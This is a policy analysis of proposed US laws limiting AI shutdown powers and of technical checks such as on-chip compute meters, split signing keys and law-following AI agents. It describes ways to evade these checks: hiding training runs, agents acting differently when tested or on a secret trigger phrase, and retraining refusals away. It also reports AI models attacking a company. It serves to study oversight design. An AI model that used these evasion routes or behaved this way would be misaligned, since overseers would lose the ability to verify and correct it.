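Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Trahan has since revised it, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The revision would no longer override stronger state laws. It keeps a power to block models, and opponents of abuse should check that it also keeps the July version's limits on that power.

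Those limits are fairly strong, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The commerce secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order, then a 90-day final order if a written finding supported it. Any renewal would require a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. The secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing, and the developer could then go to federal court in Washington.

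The deadlines would still have allowed something like the 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models in June. A secretary could restrict a model for 135 days before needing a fresh finding, which he would write himself. A developer that defied an order while waiting for a judge would risk penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, for a maximum of at least $450 million over the provisional period. The summary calls the procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds", so an official could avoid it by giving a different ground, such as export control. A stronger clause would cover any order with the same effect, whatever its stated reason.

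Under the bill, private verification organisations would test the largest developers' safeguards and refer imminent dangers to the commerce secretary, which separates testing from coercion. But an under secretary appointed by the secretary would license the verifiers and could revoke their licences, for example if new technology made their methods obsolete. Verifiers would have to prove their independence from the AI industry to get a licence, but not from the White House. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill also leaves out the whistleblower protections in the longer draft it grew out of.

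Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalising the Trump administration's existing approach. A formal system could give developers clear criteria and a right of appeal that they now lack. But a licensing official can hurt a company just by delaying a decision. Automatic approval after a deadline would prevent this, but a dangerous model might then be released because overworked staff had not finished reviewing it.

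The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of the developer's research. A controller could abuse these powers by restricting one company and sparing its rival, and one who wanted to race would leave them unused. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process and says the emergency authority is for a "serious and immediate danger".

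The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would not start for 18 months. If the bill became law in June 2027, the current administration would have a year and a half in which it could halt models before most of the testing and safety standards took effect in December 2028, a month before the next president takes office. Congress could fix this by starting the procedural protections on the same day as the emergency power.

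The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order a developer to slow or shut down an AI system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to increasingly capable systems, and Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that its sponsors cited the July attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face. The test as described is very broad, since almost any frontier model might be able to cause a catastrophe in the wrong hands. The secretary would not need the other two officials to agree, and the president can dismiss all three.

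In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. Before blocking a model, officials would have to go to court and show a judge an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that the harm would have to reach about the same level as in the FRONTIER Act, and that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. Developers could pay their own evaluators if the payment didn't affect the evaluators' independence.

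Of the five, this one leaves the least room for abuse by officials but the most for recklessness by companies. Anthropic has an interest in the result as a developer and as the target of the 2026 orders. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering the opposite sequence in September, in which the government would block a release and the company could then sue.

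The table compares the five proposals. A question mark means that neither the sponsor's announcement nor press reports mention the safeguard, although the bill's text may contain it.

| Safeguard | FRONTIER (July version) | MONITOR | SAFE AI draft | AI Kill Switch | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow purpose | Yes, with a loose definition of "imminent" | ? | Partly | Weak | Yes |
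| Limits on sharing data | Partly | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Testers separate from those who compel | Yes, but Commerce licenses them | Yes, outside verifiers | No, both in Commerce | ? | Yes, outside evaluators |
| Several people must agree | No | ? | ? | No, consultation only | Yes, a judge |
| Published reasons | Stated in the order and sent to Congress | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Fast judicial review | After the order | ? | "Due process", no details | ? | Before the order |
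| Expiry dates | 45 and 90 days | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Capacity spread over branches and states | State attorneys general get reports; overrides some state laws (the revision does not override stronger ones) | Stronger state laws stand | Stronger state laws stand | ? | Overrides some state laws |
| Protected staff | No | ? | ? | ? | ? |

Staff protection is the clearest gap, and it would be easy to fill because Congress could attach the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to any of these bills. The act would cover company employees, but government evaluators would need separate protection. They would need it particularly under the SAFE AI draft, which would put many of them inside companies, where they might see something their own superiors wanted to hide.

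### Whether safeguards would hinder a rescue

The delays these safeguards impose hinder honest officials as well as abusive ones. People who expect AI emergencies to unfold within hours therefore have a serious objection to all of these safeguards.

The objection is strongest against safeguards that apply before an order takes effect. Suppose a law requires a judge's approval for any shutdown, and approval takes three days. In a real emergency, the delay would cause 30 units of harm. An abusive order would cause 40, and the judge would block half of such orders, so the rule would prevent an average of 20 units of harm each time an official sought one. The rule would therefore reduce total harm only if fewer than 40% of the orders officials seek are genuine.

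Another rule would let the official act at once but end the order unless the official convinces a judge within three days. Preparing the case during a real emergency adds only 3 units of harm. Abusive orders do some harm before the judge stops them, so the rule prevents 15 units instead of 20. It is worth having if fewer than 83% of orders are genuine, and it is better than prior approval if more than about 16% are.

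American surveillance law already allows emergency action before court review. The attorney general can authorise the wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent immediately, but has to apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court within seven days. Between 1979 and 2012, the court refused only about a dozen of some 34,000 applications. The government often changed or withdrew weak applications before the court ruled, but the judges usually heard only the government's side. A court that reviewed AI shutdowns would need to hear from the developer as well.

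The government may also need compulsion less often than the objection assumes. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off faster than any official, and will usually want to if people are dying. An order matters when the developer denies the danger, when stopping would cost it too much money, or when its executives are the danger. In those cases the developer has good lawyers and a strong reason to delay through hearings and appeals. A law can keep the order in force during the hearing, but then a company that has done nothing wrong also stays shut until the hearing ends.

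## Technical limits built into monitoring tools and AI systems

Technical limits can work earlier than legal safeguards, which somebody has to enforce, often after the damage has begun. An official can't misuse information that a monitoring tool never produces, or commit a crime using an AI system that rejects the instructions. But somebody has to be able to repair and update these systems, and that person may also be able to remove the limits.

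### A tool that answers one question

An old-fashioned electricity meter shows the supplier how much power a household used in a month, but not whether it ran an oven or a computer. A smart meter that reports every few seconds can reveal a good deal about which appliances the household is using. Some engineers want to monitor AI chips with something closer to the old meter.

Suppose a law forbids training a model with more than 10^26 operations without permission. The inspector needs to know only whether a training run exceeded that limit. Recent papers on verification describe parts that would fit together as follows.

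1. Each chip generates a pair of linked keys. The private key never leaves the chip, and a public register lists the other one. The chip signs its reports with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to check that a report came from that chip.
2. A meter inside the chip counts its work, for example in clock cycles. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chips already have such counters, but that users can reset them, so this one would have to be tamper-resistant.
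3. During training, the chip occasionally computes a hash of the model weights in its memory. A hash is a short string calculated from a larger file. Changing the file changes the string, and nobody can practically work back from the string to the file.
4. When a job ends, the system issues a signed certificate that says what kind of job it was and how much computing it used. The owner keeps the certificates until an inspection.
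5. The inspector adds up the certificates and compares the total with what the chips could have done in that time. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains, an owner can account for all the computing only by disclosing every certificate.
6. The owner sends the full training record to a data centre that both sides trust. Its staff repeat parts of the training and check that the results match the hashes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this step and the logging of weights on chips.

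Inspectors only need to examine a random sample of chips. If 5% of the chips held false logs, a sample of 60 would include at least one such chip about 95% of the time.

The inspector learns how many chips there are, how much work they did and what the hashes are, but doesn't see the weights, the training data or customers' questions. Almost everything about the training is visible at the trusted data centre, which makes it the obvious target for spies. The design moves the secrets to this neutral site, so both sides have to believe it will stay neutral.

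### Checking whether a run passed the limit

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second. In 200 days they could perform about 1.73 × 10^26 operations, which is enough to break the law. The company produces these records, in units of 10^26 operations:

| Use of the chips | Amount |
|---|---|
| Training run A | 0.60 |
| Training run B | 0.45 |
| Answering customers | 0.50 |
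| Idle time | 0.18 |
| Total | 1.73 |

Neither training run passed 1.00, and the records account for everything the chips could have done, so the chips had no capacity left for a hidden run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls this method compute accounting. It lets a developer prove that something did not happen, which is otherwise very hard.

If the company withheld the 0.50 for customers, the inspector would have to consider that the missing work might belong to run A, bringing it to 1.10. The accounts don't have to be perfect, but the largest declared run plus the missing amount has to stay below the limit. Here that allows a gap of up to 0.40.

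The company might also train one model in two stages and present them as separate runs, A and B, which together come to 1.05. If B started from A's finished weights, the hashes would match, but the company could hide the match by altering a single weight. The trusted data centre would therefore have to repeat the start of run B and confirm that it began with random weights.

The inspector could need even less information if secure hardware did the calculation and released only whether any run had passed the limit. But an inspector who could choose a new limit each time could work out a run's size by asking whether it passed 0.50, then 0.75, and so on, halving the range of possible sizes with each question. Ten questions would narrow the range to about a thousandth of the original. Protecting privacy therefore requires preventing the inspector from changing the limit, as well as hiding the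 data.

There will be pressure to make monitoring tools check more. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers violators who do forbidden research on a secret cluster and then use a larger, monitored one for the main training. To catch them, it proposes checking the algorithms and training data used on monitored clusters, with automated review of the code to protect privacy. Automation can keep officials from reading a company's code, but someone still decides what the software looks for. A hostile controller could add political material to the list of prohibited data, restricting what the company can train on without exposing its secrets.

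### Privacy, central control and backdoors

O'Gara and colleagues don't assume that governments would use such hardware well. If the hardware leaked information, developers might copy each other's breakthroughs and race harder, and fear of leaks could have a similar effect. Even an honest monitoring agency would attract hackers, who might use its controls to disrupt legitimate work.

In the 1990s, the National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip for telephones. Its hardware backdoor let government agencies listen to calls once they had established their authority to do so. Critics objected that the chip threatened privacy and had weaknesses that could cause leaks, and hardly anyone adopted it.

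The proposed remedies start with monitoring only large clusters of the most powerful chips, and perhaps only for catastrophic risks. Owners would know about and consent to each disclosure. Engineers would publish how the monitoring works but not the rest of the chip's design, and regulators would review the rules at least once a year. Any update to the mechanism could require several countries to agree.

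Another suggestion is to have chips enforce agreed rules themselves, so that less data has to leave the data center. This protects secrets well, but it replaces surveillance with coercion. A chip can block a job without reporting anything to officials, but if it blocks one by mistake, the company needs someone with the authority to correct it.

O'Gara and colleagues add that authoritarian governments already have facial recognition and internet censorship, so "the marginal impact relative to existing digital surveillance activities is unclear". They are right to compare against existing tools, but an unclear effect could still be large. Counting operations in data centres would probably add little to a government's ability to track its citizens. If the hardware could also disable chips, it could add a great deal to the government's ability to punish a company, because existing surveillance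 tools can't shut down a company's computing.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball argues that on-chip hardware that examines computations for malicious use could become a backdoor. He cites a recent case in which hackers linked to China got into American telecommunications systems, at least partly through access that the law requires for police wiretaps. Ball also expects monitoring to push some AI use into an underground market and to encourage rival countries to make their own chips.

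The wiretap case is good evidence against hardware that can read what a chip is doing. It is weaker evidence against a meter that can only report a signed count, since a thief who stole the meter's key could forge counts but couldn't read anyone's work. But if officials can change the chip's software, they may be able to use the update system as a backdoor, replacing the counter with a program that reads the chip's memory.

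*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes security hardware that would accompany AI chips. The paper's design requirements include having no backdoors, and it calls for third parties to be able to verify that the system works as expected. Ruling out backdoors would be hard. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture the most serious threat from a hostile state, because it could affect a whole production run.

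Ansari's feasibility study concludes that the conflicts over privacy and sovereignty "cannot be resolved through better engineering alone". Ansari argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible, and that countries that import chips will resist giving a remote switch to the countries that make them.

The claim about privacy is a little too strong. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and in principle it could show that a training run stayed below a limit. The study cites a judgement that such proofs take too much computation at this scale, but better engineering might change that. The argument about control is much harder to answer, because a president who can withhold a chip's licence has power over its owner however well the chip protects the owner's private information.

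### Who holds the signing keys

These chips would accept new software only with the right digital signature, so whoever holds the signing key could change what the tool checks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes dividing this power by requiring enough people or institutions from a fixed list to approve each update. The table shows the options for a system with five keys.

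| Signatures needed | Keys an abuser must control | Refusals that block an urgent repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring more signatures makes abuse harder, but it also makes it easier for one or two holders to block a fix for a dangerous flaw. The number could depend on the update, so that repairing a fault might take three signatures and letting the chip report anything new might take five. The holders would then need their own experts, because an abuser could describe a new reporting function as a repair.

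The protection fails if the president can dismiss enough of the holders, as with legal orders that need several signatures. A better list might include the chipmaker, a court, an office that works for the legislature, and institutions abroad. A government could still try to compel a domestic company to sign, but it would find it harder to compel a foreign one.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) presents shared signatures as a way to give states a lasting say over how others use AI. A state that can make its own chips could leave the arrangement by producing chips without the mechanism, although the other states would have time to react. But foreign key holders might block a repair to gain an advantage in an unrelated dispute.

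The most important rule is the one that governs how the other rules can be changed. The technical paper allows for updates that alter how the chip accepts later updates. A controller who gathered enough signatures once could use them to reduce the number required to one, and then approve every later update alone. Engineers could prevent this by making the rule permanent, but then nobody could replace a lost key or remove a key holder who had become corrupt.

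The internet's address system already relies on a split key. At its key ceremonies, at least three of the seven volunteers assigned to a site must take part before anyone can use the master key. Getting rival governments to share keys to AI chips would be much harder. Ansari gives the lowest maturity rating, "speculative", to a related proposal under which a large training run could start only after several parties had signed. The proposal has no prototype, and its designers would have to decide what happens when one party doesn't answer.

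### AI that refuses illegal orders

Dividing a key does not stop a controller from replacing reluctant officials with obedient software. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a limit into the software. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, would serve the people they work for but refuse to break important laws, such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The article calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen".

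One paper gives the example of a prisoner who says something disrespectful to a guard. The warden forges a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner permanently loses some of his sight. In the United States, the prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he could not sue it, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. The medical staff would not be liable, since the agent had deceived them, and the state might be immune. Because the agent would have no punishment to fear and possibly nobody would have to pay damages, the authors want such systems built to refuse illegal actions before a government uses them.

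They considered keeping AI agents out of government altogether, but are sceptical of the idea because agents could improve public services and officials may need trusted AI to supervise other AI. These are good reasons for using agents in general, but weaker ones for letting them run prisons, where a human warden may be worth the extra cost.

In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if officials first prove, through a specified test, that the agents follow the law. A good test would mix plainly illegal orders with lawful but unpleasant ones and disguise some of the illegal orders as routine work. It should penalise agents for refusing too much as well as too little, because an agent that rejected lawful orders would obstruct policies that people had voted for.

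Passing such a test would be limited evidence. An agent that obeys one illegal order in 1,000 would refuse all 300 illegal orders in a test about 74% of the time. An agent might also behave better when it can tell it is being tested, or drop its limits when a user enters a secret phrase, which random testing would almost never find. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, add that test questions can leak into training data and that the right answers vary between jurisdictions.

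Copies of an AI agent have the same weaknesses, so a controller who finds wording that gets one copy to obey could probably use it on thousands. Human officials have different weaknesses from one another, and an argument that persuades one may not persuade the next.

### Who decides what the law is

In the 2026 disputes over Anthropic, an AI agent should have refused to issue Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with the company, which no statute authorized. Other orders would have been harder to judge. Courts ruled differently on the two supply-chain designations, and the legal basis of the export order was still unsettled in July. An agent that refused in cases like these would be deciding open legal questions by itself.

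O'Keefe and colleagues discuss having an AI agent predict what a court would decide. The agent would have to ignore the chance of a bribed judge or a presidential pardon, since neither makes an act lawful. This method ties the agent to the decisions of human judges, but courts never rule on many of the rules that bind the executive branch. It could also give one judge enormous power if a single ruling changed the behaviour of every government AI agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest that a randomly chosen panel of judges hear such disputes first.

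The president also has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. In 2002 the department's lawyers advised that waterboarding did not break the law against torture, though the department later withdrew that advice. An AI agent that had to accept the department's view would have helped with the waterboarding. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think Congress can probably require agents to refuse in such cases, but they want a stronger constitutional argument because the Supreme Court has been receptive to broad claims of presidential power.

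The law may also permit too much. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that an action can be harmless when a person does it but harmful when AI does it at great speed or scale. An agent that follows the law perfectly could read all the private records that American officials can obtain without a warrant.

### Retraining the agent or changing the law

A controller who has an agent's weights can train the refusals out of it. Ansari reports that fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training. A controller without the weights could press the developer to do it, or switch to an open model. Law-following AI therefore restrains a controller only if someone else decides which systems the government may run.

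O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making chips that run only AI agents certified as law-following by an approved body. The government could then retrain an agent but not use it without a new certificate. This makes the limit much stronger, but it gives the controller a reason to capture the certifier. If the requirement covered private chips too, a captured certifier could also decide which agents everyone else may use.

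Building AI agents to follow the law is useful against someone attempting a sudden coup, because changing the law takes longer and is more public than giving software an order. A ruler who has to persuade a legislature has lost much of the advantage of obedient software. This limit would do little against a ruler whose allies control the legislature. The Census Bureau's disclosure of Japanese Americans' names in 1943 was probably legal, so an agent that only followed the law would have handed them over, though a human clerk might have refused.

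### Which limits would survive a new controller

The table combines Ansari's ratings with the other evidence on maturity. It assumes that the new controller is hostile and has the ordinary powers of a president.

| Limit | What the controller would need to remove it | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that never collects names or content | A new tool, or a change to its software | Possible now for simple records |
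| A tamper-resistant meter in the chip | Enough signing keys, or new chips | Needs research and development |
| Hashes and repeated training | Influence over the trusted data centre | Needs research and development |
| Divided keys for software updates | Enough key holders | Common elsewhere, untested for governing AI chips |
| Several parties approving each training run | Enough signatures, or other chips | Speculative |
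| Law-following AI | Retraining, another model or a new law | Some developers instruct models to obey the law, but no test is reliable enough |

The first limit protects the past best, because no later official can recover information that nobody collected, but it protects the future less. Divided keys protect the future better, provided that the controller can't dismiss or compel enough of the key holders. Law-following AI is the weakest limit if the controller can choose the model. It is also immature, as the July attacks by OpenAI's unreleased models showed.

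Even a perfect limit in a chip would last only as long as the chip. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips currently last about three years, less than one presidential term. A controller who couldn't break the old limit could require manufacturers to leave it out of the next generation of chips, although companies and foreign governments would have time to notice and object.

A more immediate problem is that cloud companies' records, which often identify the customer, can be used years before the narrower hardware is ready. A government in a hurry will probably start with those records and may then see little reason to pay for hardware that gives it less information.
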